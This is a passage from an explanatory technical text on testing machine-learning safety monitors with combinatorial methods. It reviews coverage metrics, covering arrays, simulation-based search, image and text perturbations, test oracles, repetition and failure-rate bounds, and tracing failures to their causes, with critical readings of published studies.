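In the other experiment, they continued training the upright-digit model on rotated digits. Using only images with unfamiliar pairs brought no improvement, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Adding images from the regions of the map where unfamiliar pairs occurred did help. This fits with the California result, where the developers added the new images to all the old training data. Training on a few unusual cases alone seems to be a bad way to fill a gap in the data.

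### Looking for better features

If the result depends so much on the factors, an algorithm might find suitable ones. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They used six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, with 178 to 3,810 examples each. They divided every feature into five ranges, then trained three simple kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset.

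For each classifier, they separated the test examples it got right from those it got wrong, then measured what share of the training interactions was absent from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups to mean that coverage was better at anticipating errors. Testing six datasets at strengths 2, 3 and 4 gave 18 cases. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in ten cases, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three. All three reductions were on the same dataset, which covers varieties of rice.

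These figures make metric learning look better than it is, because the best method for each case was chosen after the results were known, and the methods had learned from all the data, including the test examples and their labels.

A more basic problem with the measure is that a small group of examples contains fewer interactions than a large one, so more of the training interactions will be absent from it, whatever the examples are. Classifiers usually get fewer examples wrong than right. The wine dataset has about 36 test examples per split, and at an accuracy of 85% about five of them are errors. Five wines with 13 features contain at most 390 pairs of values out of 1,950, while the 31 correctly classified wines can contain many more. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference grew with the accuracy of the classifier, as one would expect if it came largely from group size. One could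 separate the two explanations by comparing the errors with equally small random samples of the correctly classified examples.

### Counting how often a combination occurs

Both coverage formulas count a combination that occurs once the same as one that occurs 10,000 times. That suits conventional programs, but a model learns by adjusting its weights a little with each example, so a combination that occurs once in the training data may barely affect the model.

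Researchers have therefore begun to count how often each combination occurs. The 2021 draft by Kuhn and colleagues already included such a measure. A combination is "distinguishing" for a class if it occurs more than T times as often among examples of that class as among the rest, where the analyst chooses T. For instance, a certain combination of temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide might be common in occupied rooms and absent from empty ones. Kuhn and colleagues warn that in a small dataset, some combinations will be associated with a class by chance. This is a serious limitation for monitors, because recordings of real dangers are usually scarce.

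In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues studied skew, meaning that some combinations occur much more often than others in the training data. Their pilot used one public dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms, and it produced three findings:

1. Skew sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it.
2. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict which skews would matter.
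3. Adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect.

If these findings hold more widely, developers can't rely on a simple rule such as "at least 50 examples of every pair". They would have to measure how an imbalance affects their own model. The pilot is too small to show whether large neural networks behave the same way.

Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, studied how distinguishing combinations in the training and validation data affect a model. They also used these combinations to choose which features to keep. This worked about as well as principal component analysis, a standard method that merges features into new ones, and the result was easier to explain.

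A different approach estimates how much of the monitor's future work will involve rare conditions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines the blind spot as the total probability of all states that occur fewer than τ times in the data, where a state is a full combination of values. For τ = 1, the Good–Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n, the number of states that occur exactly once divided by the number of examples. If 60 states occur exactly once in 1,000 recordings, about 6% of future recordings will show a state that is not among the 1,000. This assumes that future conditions resemble those in which the recordings were made.

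Coverage has no such weighting, so a missing combination lowers it by the same amount whether it will occur every day or once in a decade. Both figures matter for a safety-critical monitor, because a rare combination can still cause a death. Pal and colleagues allow for this with a version of the weighted figure that multiplies each state's probability by a measure of its risk.

The blind spot depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the states. Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in data on 275 hospital admissions. For the hospital data, they defined a state by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With 275 admissions, at most 55 codes could have occurred five or more times, so a high figure was almost inevitable. Broader groups of diagnoses would have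 given a lower figure. In one set of motion data, the blind spot grew when Pal and colleagues added the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement to the type of activity, which increased the number of states from 14 to 78.

### Estimating the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a monitor's performance has been established. Lanus and Freeman propose estimating it by listing the interactions in the training data. An input is inside the estimated envelope if all its interactions are on the list, and outside otherwise. The list could also help flag unfamiliar inputs while the monitor is in service.

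Before moving a monitor to a new site, the team can collect data there and calculate set-difference coverage against the training data. Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the example of moving a model trained in the desert to the Arctic. If the training data cover the Arctic conditions well enough, the team uses the model. If another available model has better coverage, it uses that one. Otherwise, it can collect data for the gaps and continue training, or have a person watch the system more closely in conditions the training data don't cover. The Virginia Tech group has built a tool called CODEX that calculates coverage, finds samples that fill gaps and plots performance against coverage.

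*What Did I Learn?* (2025) applies a similar idea to automated driving. It proposes judging an AI route planner's competence by how many kinds of road context its training data cover, and builds on two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the operating conditions that the recorded scenarios cover. The second is the share of the recorded driving that fits a scenario category on the team's list. This second measure is a useful check on an input model, because driving that fits no category points to something missing from the list.

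An estimate based on pairs can also include inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. An adder has no hair, bears live young and can live in the woods. In the animal table, the orca has no hair and bears live young, the owl has no hair and lives in the woods, and the wolf bears live young and lives in the woods. The adder is therefore inside the envelope at strength 2, although no animal in the table is like it. At strength 3 it is outside, but higher strengths need far more data before anything counts as inside.

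The model may also not have learned a condition that is inside the envelope. The digits rotated by 90 degrees that contained only familiar pairs were all inside it, but the model failed on 79% of them. A team can use training coverage to identify where it has no grounds for trusting a monitor. To establish the envelope itself, the team has to run the monitor on separate examples from the covered conditions and count its misses and false alarms.

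## Turning test rows into images, signals and text

A row of a covering array only describes a test. To run the test, the tester has to turn a description such as "night, rain, partly hidden person" into an image the monitor can process. The tester can look for a suitable recording, stage the scene, simulate it, alter an existing example or generate a new one with a trained model. The array's coverage guarantee holds for the finished inputs only if each one contains the conditions in its row.

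### Recorded and staged scenes

Recordings come from real sensors, so they are as realistic as a test can be, but the right ones are hard to find. If ten factors each have four equally common values, only about one recording in a million matches a given full row, but one in 16 contains a given pair of values. Searching an archive for whole rows therefore makes little sense. Testers can instead keep picking the recording that contains the most pairs not yet covered, and use another method for any pairs missing from the archive.

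This relies on accurate records of the conditions. If "rain" comes from a weather station ten kilometres away, some tests labelled rainy will be dry. Recordings of a rare combination also tend to come from the same place and time, so fifty pictures of a hidden pedestrian from one evening's drive are closer to one test than to fifty. The tester also has to leave out every drive that the developers used for training.

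Staging gives more control. In the night-time braking tests described earlier, Kidd and Spivey staged all 12 combinations of outfit and street lighting with a dummy. But each test takes time and equipment, and testers have to imitate the danger. A monitor may respond differently to a dummy than to a person. Testers can switch street lights on and off but have to wait for rain, so they may run all the rainy tests on one day. If the lens is dirty that day, the results for rain will include the effect of the dirt.

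### Simulation combined with search

A simulator lets the tester set every factor exactly, including those too dangerous to stage. Once the simulation is running, more tests take little effort, so a search can use early results to choose later tests.

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) did this for a car driving down a street lined with parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out between two of them. A small neural network finds cars and people in the camera image, and a simple controller brakes or swerves if it predicts a collision. The scene has 16 factors. Thirteen are choices from a list, such as the colours of the cars, the pedestrian's clothes and whether there is fog. The other three, the starting positions of two cars and the pedestrian's walking speed, are continuous.

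For the covering array, the team cut each continuous factor into four values. This gives about 31 billion full combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the 47 tests and score each by how far the car was from breaking the rule that it must not hit anything. The score is negative if it did hit something.
2. Take the test with the score closest to zero and keep its colours, car models and fog fixed.
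3. Vary the positions and the walking speed by simulated annealing, looking for a score even closer to zero.
4. After at most 50 simulations, move on to the next best test, until the budget of 200 simulations runs out.

Serious crashes were easy to find with such a simple controller, so the team looked for scores near zero. These scores represent narrow misses and very slow collisions, which show where safe behaviour ends. In one of the 47 tests, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car swerved in time. With the covering array alone, this test would have counted as a pass, but the search turned it into a rear-end collision by changing only the continuous factors.

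Over 20 trials, the array followed by simulated annealing came closest to zero on average. The array followed by random changes to the continuous factors came second, and purely random tests came third. This ranking doesn't show how much the array itself contributed, because the random tests never concentrated on promising cases. Starting the same search from 47 random tests might have worked as well, though it would not have guaranteed that every pair occurred.

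The same method would suit a monitor, with the distance between its output and the alarm threshold as the score. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the method that adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also adds requirements for the perception system, such as classifying a road user correctly within one second after it becomes visible to the lidar. A requirement that a monitor raise an alarm in time has the same form.

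The main weakness of simulation is that simulated inputs differ from real ones, so a pass or failure in the simulator may not recur on the road. The network in the 2018 experiment had been trained on real street photographs, and the team trained it further on simulated pictures before testing it.

### Altering an existing example

The easiest method is often to alter a real input with a known label, called a seed. For sensor signals, a tester can freeze one channel by repeating its last value, or add noise or a delay. Physical faults are harder to imitate this way. A leak changes pressure, flow and temperature together, so lowering only the pressure signal creates a pattern that no leak would produce. Imitating such faults requires a test rig or a simulator, such as the one used for the reactor-pump monitor.

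*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) used seven image transformations, each with ten settings: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and shift. It tested three neural networks from a public competition run by Udacity (Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo), which predict a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees from a camera picture. The 19 seed pictures ranged from sharp left turns to sharp right turns.

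Some settings can make a picture unrecognisable, so the team kept only settings that, used alone, changed each of the three networks' predicted angles by at most 2.5 degrees. Between 16 and 50 of the 70 settings passed, depending on the seed. ACTS then generated a pairwise array for each seed, usually with about 120 tests.

In the first evaluation, a test failed if the predicted angle differed too much from the one for the seed. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, one seed produced 29 failures for Autumn and 95 for Chauffeur in 121 tests. Rambo was steadier, with no failures at all for eight of the 19 seeds. In the second evaluation, a test failed if the three networks disagreed with each other by more than the limit. Adding up the results for all seeds gives:

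| Limit on disagreement | Failed tests (of 2,046) |
|---|---|
| 2.5° | 85% |
| 5° | 58% |
| 7.5° | 32% |

Much of this disagreement may exist before the images are transformed. For one unaltered seed image, the networks predicted angles of −19.0, −15.5 and −20.8 degrees, a spread of 5.3 degrees. By the paper's formula, that image would fail at the two stricter limits.

The filter can also remove real faults. If brightening a picture slightly makes a network steer five degrees differently, that is a fault, but the filter treats the setting as invalid and removes it. The failures that remain in the first evaluation must come from combinations, but they don't show that two transformations are enough to cause a failure, since one test can apply up to seven at once. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random combinations, so it shows that the networks are fragile but not that a covering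 array is the best way to find this out.

Wan and Wang found that applying each change only at its greatest strength misses failures, because milder versions are not always easier. They combined five kinds of change to pictures with five kinds of change to the text of questions. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 combinations at full strength, the models answered 11 to 14% incorrectly under a milder combination. In one case, slight blur together with a few confused characters changed the answer from "black" to "brown". One likely reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger version may alter different letters.

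The number of tests needed also depends heavily on the choice of factors. The 25-test arrays treat the kind and strength of each change as four separate factors. If the factors were instead "picture version" and "text version", with 20 values each, covering all pairs would take all 400 combinations. Wan and Wang also used results from other models to choose the 25 combinations most likely to cause failures, and found about 80% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65 to 68%, and the pairwise arrays found little more than half. A team that has already tested earlier versions of its monitor could use those results in the same way.

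### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, present a tool that runs the small combinations and predicts the rest. It works with perturbations, which are artificial changes such as blur, each with severity levels from 0 (none) to 5. With three perturbations, the process is as follows:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and levels, which gives 6^3 = 216 combinations.
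2. TestifAI measures the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, under the 15 combinations with a single perturbation and under the 75 with two. It processes the inputs in batches and stops once the result has settled.
3. It trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on these results.
4. The random forest predicts the accuracy under the remaining 125 combinations. The tester can then ask about any region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1".

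Testing each perturbation alone would be enough if their effects were independent. For example, if blur alone left 90% of the answers correct, contrast 80% and scaling 70%, all three together would leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The tests with two perturbations show where the effects are not independent, and the random forest can learn from that.

Arif and colleagues tried the tool on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in driving scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of questions that may or may not have the same meaning. Running 91 combinations instead of 216 cut computation by 58%. Stopping early increased the reduction to between 62 and 83% for the four image tasks but made no difference for the text task. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations use at most two, and the predictions were about as accurate.

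The paper reports an overall error of less than 7%. Over 90% of the 216 estimates were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, but 91 of them were for combinations that the tool had already run. Even if all 91 were accurate, up to 17% of the other 125 could have been off by more than ten points. The largest error for a whole region was 10.9 percentage points, in the region where all three perturbations had a severity of at least 3. The tool had run none of the 27 combinations in that region, which is also where a monitor is most likely to fail.

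A covering array for three factors with six values each can cover every pair in 36 tests, and at least 20 of those tests have all three perturbations active. The array therefore samples some of the severe combinations directly. TestifAI runs 91 tests, but none has three perturbations, so it has no data from which to predict a fault that appears only when all three coincide. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and found that adding some tests with three perturbations improved the predictions.

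The predictions are also averages over many inputs, which can hide failures like those Wan and Wang found. A tester can use the predictions to decide where to test next, but they can't replace the tests.

### Images from a learned generator

All of these methods need someone to list the factors or transformations. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes CIT4DNN, a tool that learns its factors from the data instead. It builds on input distribution coverage, a measure that some of the same researchers introduced in 2022.

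Both use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder turns them back into an image. Training also pushes each number to follow a standard bell curve. Both divide the range of each number into equally probable intervals. With four intervals, for example, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

The numbers then serve as factors and the intervals as values. To calculate input distribution coverage, the tester encodes the images in an existing test set and measures what share of the possible combinations of intervals they cover. CIT4DNN instead generates new images. It builds a covering array over the intervals, picks a point within each row's intervals, and decodes that point into an image.

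For handwritten digits, the encoder uses nine numbers, and the team divided the range of each into 20 intervals. That gives 672,000 combinations of three intervals, which the tool covered with about 14,700 images; the minimum possible is at least 20^3 = 8,000. The array doesn't depend on what the images show, so a tester can reuse it for any data with the same number of hidden dimensions. Swapping its columns produces a new set of tests with the same coverage.

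The tool can also aim for rare images. Points far from the centre of the bell curves correspond to unusual images, so the tester can require every point to lie in a certain outer shell. The generator treats this requirement as a constraint and leaves out combinations of intervals that don't reach the shell. In the following table, "ordinary" tests come from the inner 99% of the distribution and "rare" ones from a shell outside the inner 99.99%. The percentages are the share of tests on which two networks trained for the same task disagreed, which Dola and colleagues count as faults:

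| Images | Ordinary | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 20% |
| Clothing | 24% | 27% |
| House numbers | 19% | 25% |
| Runway seen from an aircraft | 13% | 17% |
| Simulated driving | 6% | 6% |

In four of the five cases, the networks disagreed more often on rare images. Even the "ordinary" generated images are harder than real ones. The two networks that classify digits have error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on real test images. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of those images, compared with 5% of the generated ones. The same calculation gives upper limits of 14% for clothing and 8% for house numbers, both well below the figures in the table.

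This is partly intended, because the array includes unusual combinations as often as common ones. Some generated images may also have no correct label, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. Dola and colleagues used statistical measures and visual inspection to check how realistic the images were, but their formal comparison covered only the ordinary region.

For ordinary images, random sampling also reached full coverage, but it needed three to seven times as many images as CIT4DNN. For rare images, it generated 1.5 billion digits in an hour, of which 158,000 were rare enough, and still missed 12% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered them all in 74 seconds with about 16,000 images. Dola and colleagues also compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, a tool that searches the hidden dimensions for failures. On ordinary digits, SINVAD found 842 faults in five hours, while one run of CIT4DNN found 671.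 When CIT4DNN generated two images per row, it found 1,339 in 50 seconds.

The drawback is that people can no longer interpret the factors. A failed test might have its third number in interval 17 and its fifth in interval 2. Nobody can stage that on a test track or write it into a description of where the monitor may be used. Arif and colleagues point out that the generated inputs are not guaranteed to correspond to meaningful changes. An engineer can only look at the failures and try to see what they have in common. Full coverage is also limited to what the autoencoder has learned. If the training pictures contain no snow, a complete set of tests may not contain any either. However, the method may vary something that experts forgot to list, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

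The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the factors readable by building a covering array over object labels. It assembles composite pictures from labelled objects, so the tester knows what each picture contains, although a pasted object may not match the light and shadows around it.

### Wording and order in text

Some monitors read logs, messages or medical notes, which can describe the same event in different words. Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023), in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, treat the words of a sentence as factors and their synonyms as values. For example, if "stopped", "loud" and "noise" in the log entry "pump stopped after loud noise" each have three possible wordings, the entry has 27 versions, and nine of them can cover every pair of wordings.

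They generated such sets from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions with known answers, and ran them on the language models T5 and LLaMA. They present the experiment as showing that the method can be applied and automated. The method depends on the synonyms leaving the meaning unchanged. In a power plant, for example, a pump that "tripped" was shut down by its protection system, while one that "stopped" may simply have been switched off.

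The order of a text can matter as well as its wording. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the six-row sequence covering array for four events shown earlier to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. They counted a question as failed if any of the six new orders changed the model's choice.

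This happened for 678 of 1,465 questions, or 46%. In marketing, the model's best subject, it answered 88% of the original questions correctly, but 21% of the questions failed. In algebra, where it answered 21% correctly, 98% failed.

For four subjects, the team also tried all 23 other orders. The six orders from the array found 78% to 100% of the questions that failed under at least one of the 23. The study did not compare these six with six randomly chosen orders, which might have done about as well.

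The model sometimes gave different answers even when the order was the same, so some failures may be noise. If it changed its answer at random 5% of the time, 26% of the questions would fail at least once across six new orders, and 69% would across 23. The actual increase was much smaller, from 63 to 70 questions in business ethics, so noise probably explains only part of the result. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest repeating each combination several times within the test set, which means using a covering array with λ above 1.

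If a monitor built on a language model has to choose between "normal", "watch" and "alarm", the order in which its instructions list these options is a factor worth testing. Fixing the order would make the answers more consistent, but it wouldn't remove any preference for the first or last option. Reordering log entries needs more care, because a leak before a sensor failure is a different event from a leak after it.

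### Combinations inside the network

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied the idea to the network itself. In their tool, DeepCT, the factors are the units in a layer, and each unit is either active (its output is above zero) or inactive. At strength 2, the tests should produce all four combinations of active and inactive for every pair of units in the same layer. DeepCT takes a seed image, picks a missing combination and calculates the smallest change to the pixels that should produce it.

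The team tried this on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They first made 10,000 random changes to each of 1,000 seeds. For 266 seeds, this caused an error in at least one network. They then ran DeepCT on 50 of the other 734 seeds, and it found errors in both networks for all 50. It generated an average of about 8,000 tests per seed for the smaller network and 13,000 for the larger one, and about 10% of the tests caused errors.

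Li, Ma and colleagues disputed such results in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They argued that the errors probably come from the search for adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a network), not from the higher coverage.

The DeepCT figures fit this explanation. The tool works through the network layer by layer. For the larger network, the tests for the last layer raised the share of fully covered pairs by only 0.4 percentage points, but the published averages imply that about 70% of those tests caused errors. Units in the last layer directly affect the answer, so forcing them into a new pattern is close to forcing a different answer. Arif and colleagues note that activating more units doesn't necessarily reveal more errors and often leads to less natural inputs.

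The number of combinations is also a problem. A layer with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, each with four combinations. Ma and colleagues doubt that their way of generating tests would scale to large networks.

Some researchers still use unit activation to compare test methods. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues compared their pairwise driving pictures with pictures from DeepTest, a tool designed to activate as many units as possible. With equal numbers of pictures, the pairwise pictures activated more units in Rambo for 18 of the 19 seeds. The comparison did not count steering errors, so it does not show which method finds more of them.

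## Judging the monitor's answers

After each test, the tester needs an oracle to judge whether the monitor's answer was right. Testers call the lack of one the oracle problem. For an ordinary program, the expected output often follows from the specification. This is less common with trained models because, as Lanus and Freeman point out, AI is often needed where no other system can label the same data correctly. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (Herbold and Haar, 2020) mentions a view in the literature that users are the only possible oracle, which for a safety monitor would mean learning about misses from accidents.

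### Sources of the right answer

The simplest solution is to cause the danger on purpose. An engineer who partly closes a valve on a test rig knows that something is wrong and when it started. The team still has to decide how severe a fault must be before the monitor should raise an alarm, because a valve that is 1% closed should not trigger one.

A simulator also provides the right answer, because it records where every pedestrian is at every moment. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) used simulated street crossings to test a pedestrian detector, which failed systematically for children and did worse in fog. But the simulator counts a pedestrian as present even when they are hidden from the camera behind a parked van, so the tester needs a rule for when a person counts as visible. The study found that its assumptions about visibility were sensitive to the contrast between the pedestrian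 and the background, and needed a more explicit definition.

Experts usually have to label recordings from real operation. Even a few mistakes matter when danger is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recordings show a dangerous condition, and an expert labels all of these correctly but mislabels 1% of the other 980 as dangerous. About ten of the 30 recordings labeled dangerous are then harmless, and a perfect monitor would seem to miss a third of the dangers. Having a second expert label the recordings independently helps, but adds to the cost.

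An oracle can require more resources than the tests themselves. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) report in *BayesFLo* that establishing the expected behaviour of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, requires eleven data collection sites across the US and hundreds of hours of radar recordings.

### Relations between two answers

Testers who don't know the right answer to either of two tests may still know how the answers should be related. This is the idea behind metamorphic testing. *SETA* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a condition

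M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃)) = True

where x is an input, x̃ is an altered version of it, and f(x) and f(x̃) are the system's outputs. A correct system must satisfy the condition.

One useful relation for a monitor is that a worse fault must not lower the alarm score if everything else stays the same. Suppose the scores for a small, medium and large leak are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing what any of the scores should be. With a threshold of 0.6, this monitor would raise an alarm for the medium leak but not for the large one.

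The rows of a covering array usually differ in several factors at once, so the tester can't compare them in this way. Each row needs a second test that differs only in the severity of the fault, which can double the number of tests. The tester still needs the other oracles, because a monitor that gives every input the same score never violates this relation.

The tester has to know how a transformation affects the right answer. Mirroring a street scene doesn't change whether a pedestrian is in the way, but it reverses the correct steering angle. Raising a pressure signal by 10% may take it past the safe limit, making an alarm the right answer. Dimming a picture slightly should make no difference, but dimming it to black leaves nothing to detect.

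Combining transformations makes it harder to judge the monitor's answers. Blur or darkness alone may leave a pedestrian recognisable, but the two together may hide the person completely. People therefore need to look at some of the most heavily altered inputs before the team counts the failures as misses.

It also helps to test the unaltered input. Wan and Wang counted a failure only if the model had answered the original question correctly, which separates errors caused by the changes from errors the model already made. A team that does this with a monitor should report misses on unaltered inputs separately, since they are just as dangerous.

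### From a score to a verdict

The team should set each test's pass mark and the monitor's alarm threshold before seeing the results. If the team changes the threshold because of a failed test, it has to repeat the tests that passed, because the change can cause new errors.

A late alarm can be as bad as none. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian becomes visible 30 metres ahead, the monitor has about 1.2 seconds to raise the alarm. At 60 km/h, it has only 0.6 seconds. The permitted delay therefore has to depend on each test's factor values, such as speed.

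*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case where such a limit matters. Heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, a low sun and a partly hidden stop sign together delayed detection so much that the situation became unsafe. The system might still have passed a test that checked only whether it ever detected the sign.

For a test in which a danger begins at a known time, the verdict depends on when the alarm starts:

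- before the danger begins: a false alarm
- after it begins but within the permitted delay: a correct alarm
- later or never: a miss

The test should start with a period of normal operation. Otherwise, a monitor whose alarm is always on would appear to detect every danger. The team also has to decide how to treat a flickering alarm. For example, they could count an alarm only if it lasts at least a second.

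Misses and false alarms need separate limits. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) maps the combinations of weather and light in which a vehicle detector reaches a required F1 score. Unlike separate limits for fog and rain, the map shows which mixtures of the two the detector can handle. But F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). A detector with 60% precision and 90% recall has the same F1, 72%, as one with 90% precision and 60% recall, although the first misses 10% of objects and the second misses 40%. Separate maps for misses and false alarms would be better for a safety monitor.

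The limit on false alarms should be set per unit of time. A monitor that makes a decision every second makes 86,400 a day. If 0.01% of these are false alarms, the operators get about nine a day and may start to ignore alarms.

### Testing normal conditions

False alarms can also depend on combinations of conditions. The monitor might mistake a cold start for a leak only when a sensor is slightly out of calibration. If every test includes a danger, the tests cannot reveal such a false alarm.

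Adding the presence or absence of danger as another factor in a pairwise array is not enough. The pedestrian monitor has three values each for lighting, weather, clothing and speed, and nine tests cover all pairs of these values. Adding the presence of a pedestrian as a fifth factor raises the minimum to ten tests. If five of them have no pedestrian, they cover at most five of the nine combinations of lighting and weather. The other combinations occur only with a pedestrian, when an alarm is correct, so the tests cannot reveal false alarms in those conditions.

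The tester can instead build one covering array for dangerous conditions and another for normal ones. The normal array can omit the pedestrian's clothing, but covering lighting, weather and speed still takes nine tests, so the two arrays have 18 tests in total. The normal array should also include harmless events that resemble danger, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road.

### How often to repeat a combination

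*Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) explains that the standard definition of a covering array assumes a repeated test always gives the same result. A trained model may fail on a combination only some of the time, so the tester has to decide how many times to test each combination.

If a monitor fails with probability q whenever a certain combination occurs, n independent tests of the combination all miss the problem with probability (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, the tester needs (1 − q)^n to be no more than 0.05:

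| Probability of failure | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, running one picture 29 times reveals no more than running it once. The tester needs 29 different pictures of the combination, preferably from different places and days.

A covering array with λ above 1 can provide these repetitions. The number of extra tests needed depends on the number of factors. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) gives an example with 2,000 factors of seven values each. About 6.0 million tests are enough to cover every combination of six factors once, and about 9.1 million are enough to cover each one ten times. The increase is much less than tenfold because the 6.0 million tests already contain each combination about 50 times on average.

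Input models for monitors are much smaller. With ten factors of four values each, about 30 tests cover every pair, and each pair occurs about twice on average. Covering every pair 29 times takes at least 29 × 16 = 464 tests. A team could save tests by repeating only the more dangerous combinations 29 times. Increasing the strength also repeats pairs more often. With these factors, an array that covers all triples contains each pair at least four times, once with each value of any third factor.

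When each combination is tested many times, requiring zero failures can be too strict. A monitor that fails 1% of the time has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 tests. The team therefore has to decide how many failures it will accept for each combination, though for a severe danger that number may still be zero.

### What a run of passes implies about the failure rate

The same formula can put a limit on how often a monitor fails in service. Suppose n tests are random draws from the conditions of operation, and the monitor passes them all. If it failed at a rate p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

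p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n. After 299 tests without a failure the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Testers can estimate the miss rate only from tests that include a danger. Thousands of hours of normal operation may show that false alarms are rare, but not that misses are. If ten sites each have two dangerous events a year, collecting 299 of them takes 15 years. Testers therefore often have to create dangers, and the bound then holds only if these resemble those that occur in service and come in the same proportions.

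The bound does not apply to the tests in a covering array, because they are not drawn at random from operation. Suppose the pedestrian monitor fails half the time in dry daylight, which makes up 80% of its operation, and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate in service is then 40%. Only one of the nine tests in the array combines daylight with dry weather, so the monitor has a 50% chance of passing them all. If it did, putting n = 9 into the formula would wrongly place the failure rate below 28%. The monitor would have only a 1% chance of passing nine tests drawn at random from operation.

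Random tests would probably miss rare combinations. A team therefore needs a covering array to look for dangerous combinations and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* criticises earlier proposals that adapt combinatorial coverage to AI for not considering that AI draws statistical inferences.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

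A failed test doesn't by itself identify the combination responsible. Each of the nine pedestrian tests contains six pairs of values, and each pair occurs in only one test. If one test fails, all six pairs are equally suspect.

In larger arrays, passed tests can rule out some of the suspects. Ji and colleagues analysed a version of the TCAS program with a documented fault. The program has 12 inputs, and 19 tests covered every pair of values. Two tests failed, and they had the same value for only five inputs. If a single combination caused both failures, it must be among these five values. Two of the five are also the same in three of the tests that passed. The table shows the other three:

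| Test | Separation if climbing | Separation if descending | Climb restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 399 | 640 | Yes | Failed |
| 15 | 399 | 640 | Yes | Failed |
| 5 | 399 | 840 | Yes | Passed |
| 8 | 0 | 640 | Yes | Passed |
| 17 | 399 | 640 | No | Passed |

Each passed test differs from the failed ones in one of the three columns. The cause must therefore include all three values, which together match the documented fault exactly. The array was built to cover pairs, so it contained this triple only by chance.

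The two failures could also have had separate causes. Ji and colleagues allow for this by calculating a probability for each of the 149 suspect pairs and triples. The true cause ranked first, with a probability of 55%. Two older methods examine pairs before triples, so an engineer using them would have had to rule out eight pairs before reaching the true cause.

The second example shows why follow-up tests are useful. The team extended the Bosch pedestrian model to 15 factors and, without running a real system, assumed a failure whenever the road has reflections and the car is going fast. Six of the 23 tests then failed. But rain with a particular state of the sky also occurred in all six and in none of the others, so the results fit both explanations, and the method gave each a probability of 50%. It ranked the right one first only after the team gave the newly added factors, including speed,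 a higher prior probability of causing failures. One further test with reflections and high speed but no rain would have shown which explanation was right.

Follow-up tests can also start from a single failure. The tester changes one factor at a time, and if the failure disappears, that factor is probably part of the cause. With ten factors, this takes ten tests if the failure occurs every time. If it occurs only half the time, each test needs about five runs, or about 50 in total.

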